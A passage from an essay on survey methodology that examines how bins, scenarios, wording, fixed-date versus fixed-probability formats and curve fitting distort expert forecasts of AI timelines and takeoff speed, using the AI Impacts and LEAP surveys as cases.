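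Respondents might also think that the designer chose options of roughly equal probability, which would make it reasonable to give each an equal share. Benjamin reports an experimental market that tested this. Students traded claims on sports results, such as a basketball team winning between 4 and 11 playoff games. For some students, the organisers split that claim into 4–7 and 8–11. Each group knew the other groups' divisions, so nobody had reason to treat one division as informative. The split claims still cost more in total than the single one throughout the eight-week experiment.

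### A worked example

A simple model treats a reported probability as a mixture of what the person believes and an equal share for each option. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, use a model of this kind. Suppose that belief has a weight of 0.7 and equal shares have a weight of 0.3:

reported share = 0.7 × belief + 0.3 × (share of options).

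Take someone who believes there is a 10% chance that takeoff will last less than a year.

| Options offered | Options under a year | Calculation | Reported chance of under a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year / over 1 year | 1 of 2 | 7% + 15% | 22% |
| Under 1 year / 1–5 years / 5–20 years / over 20 years | 1 of 4 | 7% + 7.5% | 14.5% |
| Under 1 month / 1–6 months / 6–12 months / over 1 year | 3 of 4 | 7% + 22.5% | 29.5% |

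Her belief is the same in every row, but she seems twice as worried about a fast takeoff in the last row as in the second. A designer interested in fast takeoffs will want more detail at that end, and this alone will raise the total there.

The weight of 0.3 is an assumption. In the coin experiments, comparing the answers for eleven and three options gives a weight of about 0.67 for the adults and 0.19 for the students, so no single value fits both groups. The weight must also be small for many people who type a single percentage. If a yes-or-no question pulls answers towards 50%, a weight of 0.3 would keep every answer at or above 15%, and an answer of 5% or less would require a weight of 0.1 or lower. At least half of the AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey answered 5% or less to the general extinction question.

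In that survey, the average for "extremely bad", one of five outcomes, was far below the average for the yes-or-no extinction question. Partition dependence may still help explain the gap, because a tendency to give each option an equal share would pull the yes-or-no answer towards 50% and the "extremely bad" answer towards 20%.

If two random groups see the same question with different options, an analyst can use the model to estimate the underlying belief from their answers. In the example, the reported chance is 22% when half the options are under a year and 14.5% when a quarter are. The weight on an even split across the options is therefore 7.5 / 25 = 0.3, and the belief is (22% − 15%) / 0.7 = 10%. Clemen and Ulu tested a model-based correction and found little or no partition dependence in the corrected answers. The method assumes that both groups give the even split the same weight,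 so it works better for averages than for individuals.

### Partitions hidden in the wording

The wording of a question can suggest a set of possible answers even when none are listed. *Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?* makes people think of two answers, yes and no, while *Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?* makes them think of seven days. An unsure person may start from 1 in 2 with the first wording and 1 in 7 with the second. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated several well-known experiments on such wordings with 603 Americans. In one of the original experiments, people read part of a recommendation letter and judged a job candidate's chances. Their median answer was 40% with the yes-or-no wording and 23% with the wording that brought the other candidates to mind. Ding and Feldman found this effect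 again, but it was weaker, and it did not appear consistently in two of the other tests, including one in which people chose between bets.

Respondents may therefore give a different probability that takeoff will last less than a year when asked "Will takeoff take less than a year?" than when asked "How long will takeoff last?", although the replication is a reason not to expect a large gap every time.

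Mentioning more possibilities can occasionally lower an estimate. In a study that Benjamin cites, people gave death from "any disease" a probability of 55%, but only 40% when the question listed pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis and "any other disease". The unusual examples seem to have distracted people from the common causes. Likewise, a question about loss of control over AI might get a lower answer if it lists two unusual ways it could happen than if it lists none.

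### What inflation surveys have shown

Surveys of expected inflation are the best-tested case. Central banks measure how uncertain households are about future prices by asking people to divide 100% probability among ranges of inflation. A common version has ten bins centred on zero. The inner bins cover −12% to +12% and are narrower near the middle, and the two outer bins are open-ended.

Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023), in *Measuring Inflation Expectations*, changed these bins in two large experiments, one in the United States and one in Germany. When they moved the whole scale up or down, compressed it or expanded it, the forecasts changed in the same way. The average forecast, the uncertainty and the disagreement between respondents could each change by several percentage points. Since many central banks aim for inflation of about 2%, an error of that size can make it seem that the public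 expects policy to fail.

The zero-centred scale caused problems when prices began to rise quickly. German inflation reached 7.9% in June 2022, but half the bins were for falling prices. Suppose a household expected 8% inflation and its answers followed the mixture, with a weight of 0.3 on equal shares across the bins. It would assign a 15% probability to falling prices, even if it thought them impossible. Equal shares on a symmetrical scale average zero, so its average forecast would be 0.7 × 8%, or 5.6%, and it would look much less certain than it was.

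Becker, Duersch and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing probabilistic survey scales*, found distortions of this kind in answers from 2022 and 2023. The zero-centred scale biased the average forecast and the estimated uncertainty, and led people to give inconsistent answers. An earlier version of the work, *Households' probabilistic inflation expectations in high-inflation regimes* (2023), reports a randomised trial in the German central bank's online household panel. Shifting the scale upward made people's answers in the bins more consistent with the single inflation forecasts they had given elsewhere in the survey. Researchers could run the same check in an AI survey, without knowing the true answer, by asking respondents to type a best guess for takeoff speed in years before they see any bins.

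Bins also give different results from other ways of collecting a distribution. *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations* (Boctor et al., 2024) compared bins with scenario-based questions in a large survey of American households. The same person's inflation forecast differed between the two methods. Unemployment forecasts differed less, but still noticeably.

Households see prices every week, yet their answers about inflation still shift with the bins they are offered. AI researchers know more about their subject than most households know about inflation, but they have no past takeoffs to learn from. The inflation results show that bins can distort answers about takeoff speed, but nobody has run the equivalent experiment to measure by how much.

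### The dispute over three AI scenarios

Scenarios are bins described in prose. A respondent reads several accounts of the future and picks the closest, or divides 100% among them. In late 2025, a dispute arose over such a question in the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can write a three-minute song as good as a major label's. Household robots in some modern homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid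 scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

#### Was the slow scenario slow?

In a forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard objected that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress. The survey offered no option for stagnation or modest improvement, and the label "slow" could suggest that anything less was hardly worth considering. Bouchard would have made stagnation the lowest scenario.

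Connacher Murphy, who worked on the institute's report, replied that panelists had to say which scenario would *best match* reality, so a future with less progress than the slow scenario would still count as slow. The instructions also allowed fast progress in some areas and slow progress in others. Murphy argued that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers less careful, and that other questions covered a wider range of outcomes. Some respondents had the opposite complaint: they thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

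The "best matching" rule assigns every future to a scenario, but it means that the 28% combines stagnation with substantial progress. It also doesn't remove the hint in the labels. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, thought a large effect unlikely because it would also have distorted the panel's other answers or visibly conflicted with them. He agreed that the question could have included an option for progress slower than all three scenarios. Bouchard answered that nobody can detect the effect of a wording from one version of a question. A high share for the slow scenario could be read as respondents seeing past the framing, and a low share as respondents not finding the scenario ambitious, so any result could be used to defend the wording.

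Bouchard is right that only a second version can settle this, but comparisons with other questions are useful. Bouchard cited the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users expect a reliable household robot in mid-2032, later than in the slow scenario. But by the spring of 2026, LEAP's median expert gave even odds of 80% success on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, which is more than the slow scenario requires. The scenario may therefore assume too much progress on household robots and too little on software, and a panelist has to weigh one against the other before choosing.

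Adding Tereick's option would lower each scenario's equal share from 33% to 25%. With a weight of 0.3 on that share, the probability given to the rapid scenario would fall by 2.5 points, even among people who thought stagnation impossible.

#### A percentage of panelists or a probability?

Bouchard also noticed that respondents had forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but the institute had reported the average forecast as the probability that the scenario would happen. A forecast that 55% of voters will choose a candidate does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

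The blogger titotal explained the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). Let r be a respondent's probability of rapid progress, a the share of panelists she expects to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and b the share she expects to choose it if progress isn't. The share she should expect on average is

s = ra + (1 − r)b.

With values like those in titotal's examples, r = 23%, a = 90% and b = 20%, this gives about 36%. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Under a squared-error penalty, which LEAP used, she should report the average, 36%. Under an absolute-error penalty, she should report the median, 20%, because she thinks rapid progress is unlikely.

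Turning the formula round gives r = (s − b)/(a − b), so the published 23% could stand for very different beliefs about AI.

| Panelists choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Panelists choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Probability of rapid progress behind a forecast of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

These calculations assume that people answered the question they were given. Many probably didn't, since the question ran to three and a half pages, most of it describing the scenarios. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said he had misread it as a question about which scenario would get the most votes. Any respondents who instead gave their own probability of rapid progress would make the original report closer to the truth, but the data do not show how many did.

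The institute said it asked about the panel partly because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, whereas anyone can count the panelists' votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger of the institute added that the panel's collective judgement is more trustworthy than one expert's. For example, if an expert will call progress rapid whatever happens, it is useful to know what that expert expects the other panelists to say. Karger also maintained that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence.

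Scoring is a good reason to ask about votes, but the answer still isn't a probability of rapid progress, because Bob's forecast of his peers mixes his view of AI with his view of them. A forecast of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress has an even chance and trusts the panel completely, or from someone who thinks panelists will choose at random. Karger's last point is fair, and titotal accepted it but noted that only a few of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general and that readers were likely to quote this one.

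By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report and its online summary to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. This wording describes the question accurately, but readers still can't tell from it how respondents understood the question when they answered.

For future surveys, titotal proposed three questions:

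- A: What probability do you give to slow, moderate and rapid progress?
- B: What is the probability that each of these will be the panel's most common answer?
- C: If progress turns out to be rapid, what percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"? (And the same for the other two.)

Question A records the belief most readers want to know, and analysts can score B by counting votes. titotal thought C could be scored as well, but someone would first have to decide whether progress had been rapid, which is the judgement the institute wanted to avoid. Analysts can still score A and C together if C also covers how many panelists would choose "rapid" when progress is slow or moderate. They can then calculate the share of "rapid" votes each respondent expects and compare it with the actual vote.

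### A procedure for bins and scenarios

Designers can start with an open-ended pilot in which about fifty people from the target population type a number of years, or describe in a few sentences what they expect AI to be able to do by 2030. The answers show where opinion lies before anyone has seen a range. The designer can then set the boundaries so that each bin holds about the same share of the pilot answers. If these bins influence answers in the main survey, they will pull people towards the average opinion in the pilot instead of towards an arbitrary number, though this still makes the sample look more united than it is. Boundaries should also avoid popular round answers, such as 5 and 10 years, so that everyone knows which bin those answers belong in.

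The end bins should be open, such as "under 1 month" and "over 100 years", with a separate option for "never". Open ends let everybody answer truthfully, but the range can still steer answers, as it did with the television scales, which both ended with "more than". If many people choose an end bin, the range was too narrow, and the analyst learns little about their views.

Answer options should be equally detailed on both sides of any boundary that matters. If the results will be quoted as the chance of takeoff within a year, the question should have as many options below one year as above it. Scenarios should be similar in length and vividness, and should extend as far below the expected level of progress as above it. Equal detail does not remove partition dependence. With three options on each side of one year, the person in the worked example again reports 22%, as she did with two options.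 But equal detail does prevent the designer's interest in one side from raising that side's total.

Scenarios rarely cover every possibility, so respondents also need a "none of these" option. Splitting it into "less progress than in any of these" and "more progress than in any of these" is more informative, because a single option would group someone who expects stagnation with someone who expects superintelligence next year. A text box beside these options lets respondents say if they think the scenarios combine things that won't happen together.

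Finally, the survey should randomly assign each half of the sample one of two versions of the question. Both versions should include the boundary the analyst cares about, such as one year, but one should use finer bins below it and the other finer bins above it. With 300 people in each half and answers as spread out as those to AI Impacts' general extinction question, the difference between the means has a standard error of about 1.9 points. A 15-point format effect, like the difference between the second and third rows of the worked example, would be obvious. A 2.5-point effect, like the one from adding a fourth scenario, would need nearly 700 people in each half to reach two standard errors.

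If the two random halves of the sample give similar answers, the analyst can combine them. Otherwise, the analyst should publish both results and report the weight used in any corrected estimate. Splitting the sample also helps long-running surveys, which often keep outdated bins so that results stay comparable with earlier years. For one round, half the respondents can use the old bins while the other half use the new ones. The difference between their answers shows how much of any later change comes from the change in bins.

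## Eliciting a distribution over dates or takeoff speed

A survey can collect a person's whole distribution over a quantity, such as the length of takeoff, by asking them to assign probabilities to bins. It can also name some dates and ask for probabilities, or name some probabilities and ask for dates. Respondents usually supply only three points, and an analyst estimates the rest of the curve. Whether a survey asks for dates or probabilities has made a twofold difference in how long AI researchers seem to expect HLMI to take.

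### A takeoff question in three formats

Suppose a researcher thinks that vastly better AI will probably arrive about twenty years after HLMI. She sees a 10% chance that it takes five years or less and a 10% chance that it takes more than sixty. Here is the same question in three formats, with answers that all fit her view.

| Format | Question (assume that HLMI exists) | Her answers |
|---|---|---|
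| Fixed years | How likely is it that AI vastly better than humans at all professions will exist within 10, 20 and 40 years? | 25%, 50%, 80% |
| Fixed probabilities | Within how many years do you see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that it will exist? | 5, 20, 60 years |
| Chips in bins | You have 20 chips, each worth 5%. Divide them among: under 5 years / 5–10 / 10–20 / 20–40 / 40–60 / over 60 years or never. | 2, 3, 5, 6, 2, 2 |

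Fixed-years questions are the easiest to explain, because each answer is an ordinary probability. But the designer has to guess where people's probability curves rise. If the questions asked about one, two and three years from now, this researcher would give three answers of about 4% or less, and the analyst would learn almost nothing about the other 96%.

With fixed probabilities, respondents choose their own range of dates, so the same question suits people who expect the event within months and people who expect it to take centuries. But respondents have to understand what a 10% date is, and they can give a 90% date only if they think the event has at least a 90% chance of ever happening.

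The chips come from the roulette method, one of several in the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF). The statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan developed this protocol for small groups of experts working with a facilitator. A session on takeoff would go roughly as follows:

1. The group agrees on exactly what it is estimating, including when the clock starts and stops.
2. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values.
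3. The facilitator divides that range into bins, and each expert places chips in them.
4. Software fits a curve to the chips and shows what it implies, such as a 10% chance of more than sixty years. Experts who disagree with the implication move their chips.
5. The experts compare curves, discuss the differences and agree on a distribution that an impartial observer might hold after listening to them.

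The piles of chips form a chart, so experts can see the shape of their distribution as they build it. Twenty chips are too coarse for small probabilities because each chip is worth 5%. An expert who thinks there is a 1% chance of a takeoff lasting weeks has to record either 0% or 5%. The choice of bins can also influence the answer, as it did with inflation. A web survey of thousands of researchers can't include the group discussion, but it could use the chips and show respondents the curve their answers imply.

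### Fixed years produce later dates

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues found that the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 17 years away (2040) for the half of the sample given fixed probabilities and 34 years away (2057) for the half given fixed years. They had seen the same pattern in earlier rounds and do not know which format is more accurate. They weighted the two halves equally to get the published date of 2047.

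The 17-year gap between the formats is larger than the 13-year change since 2022, the result that attracted the most attention. The change is still convincing because both surveys combined the two formats in the same way. Even the later of the two 2023 dates was 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the combined 2022 forecast.

In the fourth survey, the combined date moved again, to 2042. Portfolio calculates that the time until the 50% date fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years at the end of 2024. It does not break down the new date by format.

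The gap does not come from the curve fitting. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers from 2023. These are the medians, including those for the separate question about automating every occupation:

| Event | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) |
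|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (HLMI) | 5, 20, 50 | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| All occupations | 40, 70, 100 | 0% | 2% | 10% |

If the format made no difference, the medians from the two halves would lie on one curve, because at least half of a group reaches 50% within twenty years exactly when at least half gives twenty years a probability of 50% or more. For HLMI, the median 50% date in the first half of the sample was twenty years away, but the second half's median probability for twenty years was only 30% and did not reach 50% until year forty.

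The effect is larger for some individual occupations. AI Impacts asked half its sample how likely it was that machines could do a retail salesperson's work by 2043, and the median answer was 50%. It asked the other half for the year when that probability would reach 50%, and about 85% of them gave 2043 or earlier.

Nobody has established why this happens. The dates in the question may act as anchors, and a survey could test this by asking one group about 5, 10 and 20 years and another about 20, 40 and 80. If the first group gave a higher probability for year 20 than the second, the choice of dates would be affecting the answers.

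Another possible reason for the gap is that people asked for dates forget that HLMI may never arrive. Suppose the typical respondent sees a 30% chance that it never arrives, but assumes it will when she gives twenty years as her 50% date. Her overall probability of HLMI within twenty years would be 0.7 × 50%, or 35%, close to the 30% that the other half of respondents gave. The same assumption predicts roughly 20% for ten years, but the median answer was 10%, so it can explain only part of the gap.

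Researchers could find out which format is more accurate without waiting for HLMI. AI Impacts also used both formats to ask about 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. Analysts could take each half's curve for every task, read off the probability of success by the end of 2026, and score it. They would have to include the tasks that AI still can't do, because scoring only the successes would favour whichever format gives earlier dates.

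AI Impacts uses only the fixed-years format for its question about vastly better AI. If the format affects answers about takeoff as it affects answers about HLMI, a fixed-probabilities version would make the expected takeoff look faster. No survey has tried both versions on the same sample.

### A study where the formats seemed to agree

The format effect may depend on the subject. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. They asked when an AI system will exist that can experience the world from its own point of view, including feelings such as pleasure and pain. Some respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates and the others gave dates for fixed probabilities. The median answers were:

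| Group | Chance by 2034 | Chance by 2100 | Year with a 10% chance | Year with a 50% chance | Year with a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 25% | 70% | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
| American adults | 30% | 60% | 2030 | 2050 | 2075 |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference in the 50% dates between the formats (p = 0.88). This differs from AI Impacts' result, but comparing the 50% dates reveals little about the rest of the curve. Adults who answered with dates gave a 90% chance by 2075, while those who answered with probabilities gave only 60% by 2100.

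The comparison of 50% dates is also less direct than it looks. In the fixed-dates group, the median answer passed 50% between 2034 and 2100. The survey did not ask about any dates in between, so the date when each person's curve crossed 50% depended heavily on the curve-fitting method.

A likely reason for the disagreement at the upper end is that respondents given fixed probabilities had no way to answer "never." Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made those respondents' dates earlier and less reliable. Asked separately how likely it was that AI would never have subjective experience, researchers gave a median of 10% and the public gave 25%. Someone who answers 25% can't consistently give more than a 75% chance by any year. The public's 90% for 2075 exceeds that limit, while its 60% for 2100 is within it.

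### All tasks or all occupations

The survey's other well-known gap comes from the wording. In 2023 the 50% date was 2047 for machines that can do every task (HLMI) and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. The survey asked both questions in both formats, and the gap appears in each. Among respondents given fixed probabilities, the median 50% date was 20 years away for tasks and 70 for occupations. The gap was 104 years in 2022 and 56 years in the fourth survey.

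Besides the differences in instructions and question order, Grace and colleagues suggest that people may think of an occupation as including physical work, or may imagine employers actually replacing their staff, although the question told them to consider only what is feasible. Respondents also had to name an occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable, and having just thought of such a hard case, they may well have given a later date for all occupations.

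The format makes the occupations date especially sensitive to how the curves are fitted. The fixed-years version stopped at 50 years, where the median answer was 10% and the mean about 25%, so the 50% date for that half of the sample has to be extrapolated from the fitted curves. A designer who expected such late dates could add a question about 100 or 200 years.

Reviews sometimes confuse the two events further. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the 69-year gap as a framing effect, but describes HLMI as AI that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That definition comes from an older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), whose median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. A gap of several decades would be unsurprising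 if AI Impacts had defined HLMI that way, but its definition requires AI to be capable of *every* task.

Adamczewski would merge the answers on tasks and occupations into one headline date, because he regards the two questions as versions of the same one. He looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the later date for occupations. He argues that readers will remember a single number whatever the survey does, so it should supply one that reflects both questions. He also notes that AI Impacts already merges answers to questions that fix the year with answers to questions that fix the probability.

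Merging the fixed-year and fixed-probability answers is safer than merging the answers about tasks and occupations, because people answering with fixed years and fixed probabilities are describing the same event. If "all occupations" makes people think of plumbers and employers' hiring decisions, while "all tasks" makes them think of software, the merged date of 2073 describes neither event. Adamczewski is right that the later date gets too little attention, but a report can fix that by giving both dates in the same sentence.

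### Fitting a curve to three points

Analysts fit curves to get values between and beyond the points that people supply. They need these values to combine the two formats, and to compare answers about "twenty years from now" given in 2022, when the phrase meant 2042, with those given in 2023, when it meant 2043.

A common choice for a delay is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the number of years follows a bell curve. It has two parameters: the median m and the spread σ. Its 10% and 90% quantiles are

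m × exp(−1.28σ) and m × exp(1.28σ),

because 10% of a bell curve lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below its centre, and another 10% lies more than 1.28 above it.

The researcher in the first example answered 5, 20 and 60 years. Her median gives m = 20. Her lower two answers give σ = ln(20/5)/1.28 ≈ 1.08, and her upper two give σ = ln(60/20)/1.28 ≈ 0.86, so no lognormal curve matches all three. A curve fitted with the average, 0.97, has its 10% point at about 6 years and its 90% point at about 69, so the analyst has changed two of her three answers.

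The change matters more for events far out in the tail. Here is the probability of takeoff within two years, which she was never asked about:

| Spread used | 10% point | 90% point | Chance of takeoff within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08, from her lower two answers | 5 years | 80 years | 1.7% |
| 0.97, the average | 6 years | 69 years | 0.9% |
| 0.86, from her upper two answers | 7 years | 60 years | 0.4% |

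The estimate varies more than fourfold even though her answers stay the same. An analyst who cares about two-year takeoffs should ask about that duration directly.

Joining the lower half of the first curve to the upper half of the last one would match all three answers. Adamczewski uses a smoother version of this idea, drawing curves through every point a respondent gives. He objects to the gamma distribution in the AI Impacts analysis because it also has only two parameters. The usual fitting method makes this worse because it minimises the squared difference between the stated and fitted probabilities, so a five-point error counts the same near 50% as near 99%. For one respondent, the fitted curve raised a 90% chance within 150 years to 99.98%, a 777-fold increase in the odds. Adamczewski judged the fit extremely poor for more than 15% of responses.

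Averaging the forecasts nearly eliminates these errors. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with curves that match every point, the combined forecast hardly changed. Other families of curves and a better measure of fit also made little difference. Most of the individual fits were already acceptable. The choice of curve therefore has very little effect on the survey's 50% date, though it matters a lot when studying individuals or rare outcomes.

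The rule for combining people's forecasts has a much larger effect. AI Impacts takes the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski takes the median, which gives lower probabilities for early years and higher ones for late years, so the distribution looks narrower. On the occupations question, a few people with high probabilities pull the mean up in the early years, and a group who give low probabilities even for dates centuries away hold it down later. With the mean, the combined forecast does not reach 80% until 2843. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice.

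He is more confident about how to report the result. He recommends giving two points on the curve and the range of opinion, instead of the 50% date alone. For tasks and occupations combined, he summarizes the forecast as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of respondents ranged from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. These figures show both how uncertain the combined forecast is and how strongly researchers disagree.

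### Leaving room for "never"

A gamma or lognormal curve always rises toward 100%, so fitting one assumes that the event will eventually happen. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey estimated how many years it would take to reach a 90% chance of automating all occupations. The median answer was 100, but the mean was about a million. A few people must have entered enormous numbers, perhaps to get around the assumption by answering as close to "never" as they could.

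Let π be the probability that the event ever happens, and G(t) the probability that it happens within t years *if* it happens at all. The overall probability is

F(t) = π × G(t).

The overall 50% date is the year in which G reaches 50%/π. If π is below 50%, no such date exists.

The analyst can't reliably work out π from three ordinary answers. Someone might think there is a 40% chance that vastly better AI will never exist but, if it does come, expect a median delay of ten years after HLMI, with a spread of 1. Her answers for 10, 20 and 40 years should then be 30%, 45% and 55%. A lognormal curve with no allowance for "never" comes within about two points of all three, so the fit looks excellent. But that curve reaches 90% after roughly 450 years, even though she gives the event only a 60% chance of ever happening.

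The survey therefore has to ask about "never" directly. In its spring 2026 LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute first asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It then asked when this would happen, assuming that it did. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

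The median expert answered 80% to the first question and 2050 to the second. Multiplying the answers gives the overall probabilities:

| Year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall 50% date is around 2057 or 2058, about midway between 2050 and 2065. A headline that experts "expect AGI by 2050" would omit the condition and make the date seven or eight years too early. The table is approximate because it multiplies the medians of separate questions. An analyst with the individual answers should multiply each person's numbers before combining the results.

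The remaining 20% includes AGI that arrives in 2110 and AGI that exists in 2090 but that most panelists refuse to recognise, as well as AGI that never arrives. The panelists' judgment matters because respondents were forecasting a vote, as they were in the panel's scenario question. For takeoff, a designer could avoid much of this ambiguity by offering three outcomes before asking for dates: within 100 years of HLMI, later than that, and never.

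Readers can overlook other conditions in a distribution in the same way. The HLMI question, for example, assumes that science continues undisrupted, so the dates exclude the risk of a devastating war. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project (2026) expect AI that can replace a company's whole human research staff to arrive in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If a reader accepts a 60% chance of this on that condition, and gives the condition a 70% chance of holding, her overall probability for 2027 is 42% plus the probability she gives to a slowdown occurring and such AI arriving that year anyway. The survey should also ask for the probability of the condition, or readers will treat the conditional date as an unconditional forecast.

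### Intervals that are too narrow

The range from a person's 10% date to her 90% date is her 80% interval. If she judges her own uncertainty correctly, about 80% of such intervals will contain the true value. People's intervals usually contain it much less often, an error psychologists call overprecision.

*A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (Alpert and Raiffa, 1982) asked students for ranges with a 98% chance of containing the answers to factual questions. Only 2% of the answers should have fallen outside, but about 43% did. Training reduced this share, but not to 2%. *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) found intervals that were sometimes only 40% as wide as needed. The size of the error depended on the question. People did better when they estimated the low and high ends separately than when they gave one range.

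One reason may be that people pick a range that seems informative and pay little attention to the percentage. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% Confidence Intervals Are 50% Certain*, found that intervals had about the same width whether people were asked for high or low confidence. When people judged how likely a supposed 90% interval was to contain the true value, they sometimes put it at 50% or less, so they evidently had more doubt than their intervals showed.

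On this evidence, a fixed-probabilities question should produce a steeper curve than a fixed-years question, because respondents have to construct the interval themselves. The AI researchers' answers on subjective experience fit that pattern. With fixed probabilities, the probability they gave rose from 10% in 2030 to 90% in 2100. With fixed years, it rose from 25% in 2034 to 70% in 2100. The HLMI answers fit less well, because the fixed-years group gave lower probabilities at the early end too, and overprecision can't explain a shift of the whole curve towards later dates.

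#### Assigning a probability to every interval

*A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) tested a method in which people see the full range of possible values, divided into intervals, and judge how likely each interval is to contain the answer. The researcher then calculates an 80% or 90% confidence interval from these judgments. In three experiments, this greatly reduced overprecision compared with asking people for a confidence interval directly. The benefit held when the researchers changed the total range and the width of the intervals shown.

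For takeoff, the respondent could use the six bins in the first table. The researcher in that table would enter 10%, 15%, 25%, 30%, 10% and 10%, and the analyst would read off an 80% interval of 5 to 60 years. This format is close to the roulette method, except that respondents type numbers instead of placing chips.

The method may work partly because of another bias, partition dependence, which widens almost any distribution. Suppose someone is 90% sure that takeoff will last between 5 and 20 years, and that range is one of five bins. Under the mixture used earlier (a weight of 0.3 on equal shares), she would give it only 69%. This widening offsets some of her error if she was overconfident, but makes her look more doubtful than she is if her confidence was justified.

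Some evidence also suggests that the method makes people think harder about unlikely values. Participants who first assigned a probability to every interval later gave better intervals, even in the ordinary format. The habit of spreading probability equally can't have directly affected those later answers, because the ordinary format has no options to spread it over. But participants might still have been influenced by the wide range they had just seen.

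Takeoff speed lacks the natural limits that factual questions and short-range forecasts have. Nobody expects a city's temperature next month to reach 80 °C, but the time from HLMI to vastly better AI could be a week or three centuries. Even with open-ended bins, the method can't show how far beyond 60 years a respondent's uncertainty extends. A follow-up question for anyone who puts more than 10% in an end bin would help.

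#### Checking intervals against outcomes

Nobody can test takeoff intervals yet, but we can check the same people's forecasts of nearer events. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's panelists predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, and the public's was 3 hours. Before the survey closed, the research organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which exceeded the public's median with more than seven months of the year left.

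One surprise doesn't prove that the panelists' intervals were too narrow, since about half of all outcomes should exceed a correct median. It is more useful to check how often outcomes exceed forecasters' 90th percentiles. If a forecaster gives 80% intervals for twenty questions and nine outcomes fall outside them, rather than the expected four, a reader should treat her takeoff interval as too narrow as well. Widening it this way is only a rough correction, because errors on questions covering a few months may be smaller than errors on forecasts covering decades.

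Overprecision also makes disagreement look like a larger share of the total uncertainty than it is. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) split the variation in the experts' forecasts into each expert's own uncertainty and the differences between experts, and found that each made up about half. If every expert's distribution were only half as wide as it should be, correcting it would multiply that expert's variance by four. Individual uncertainty would then account for 80% of the total, and disagreement between experts for 20%.

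Respondents can correct some of this themselves if the survey restates their answers in words. Someone who enters 60 years as her 90% date could read: "You see a 1 in 10 chance that this takes longer than 60 years. Would you be surprised if it took 80?" If she says she would hardly be surprised, her interval is too short, and she can change it before submitting.

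## Asking a language model to pick from a set of answers

Researchers have begun to put survey questions about AI risk to language models as well as to people. A model can answer the same question hundreds of times and in many wordings, so format effects are much cheaper to measure than in a human sample. But the model's answers are harder to interpret, because prompts differ in whose opinion they request and there are several ways to determine which option the model chose.

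### Own view, prediction or role

Here are three requests based on the AI Impacts question about alignment difficulty, each with the same five options from "much easier" to "much harder".

| Request | Example | What a researcher can check the answer against |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own view | How hard is the alignment problem next to other problems in AI? | The model's other answers |
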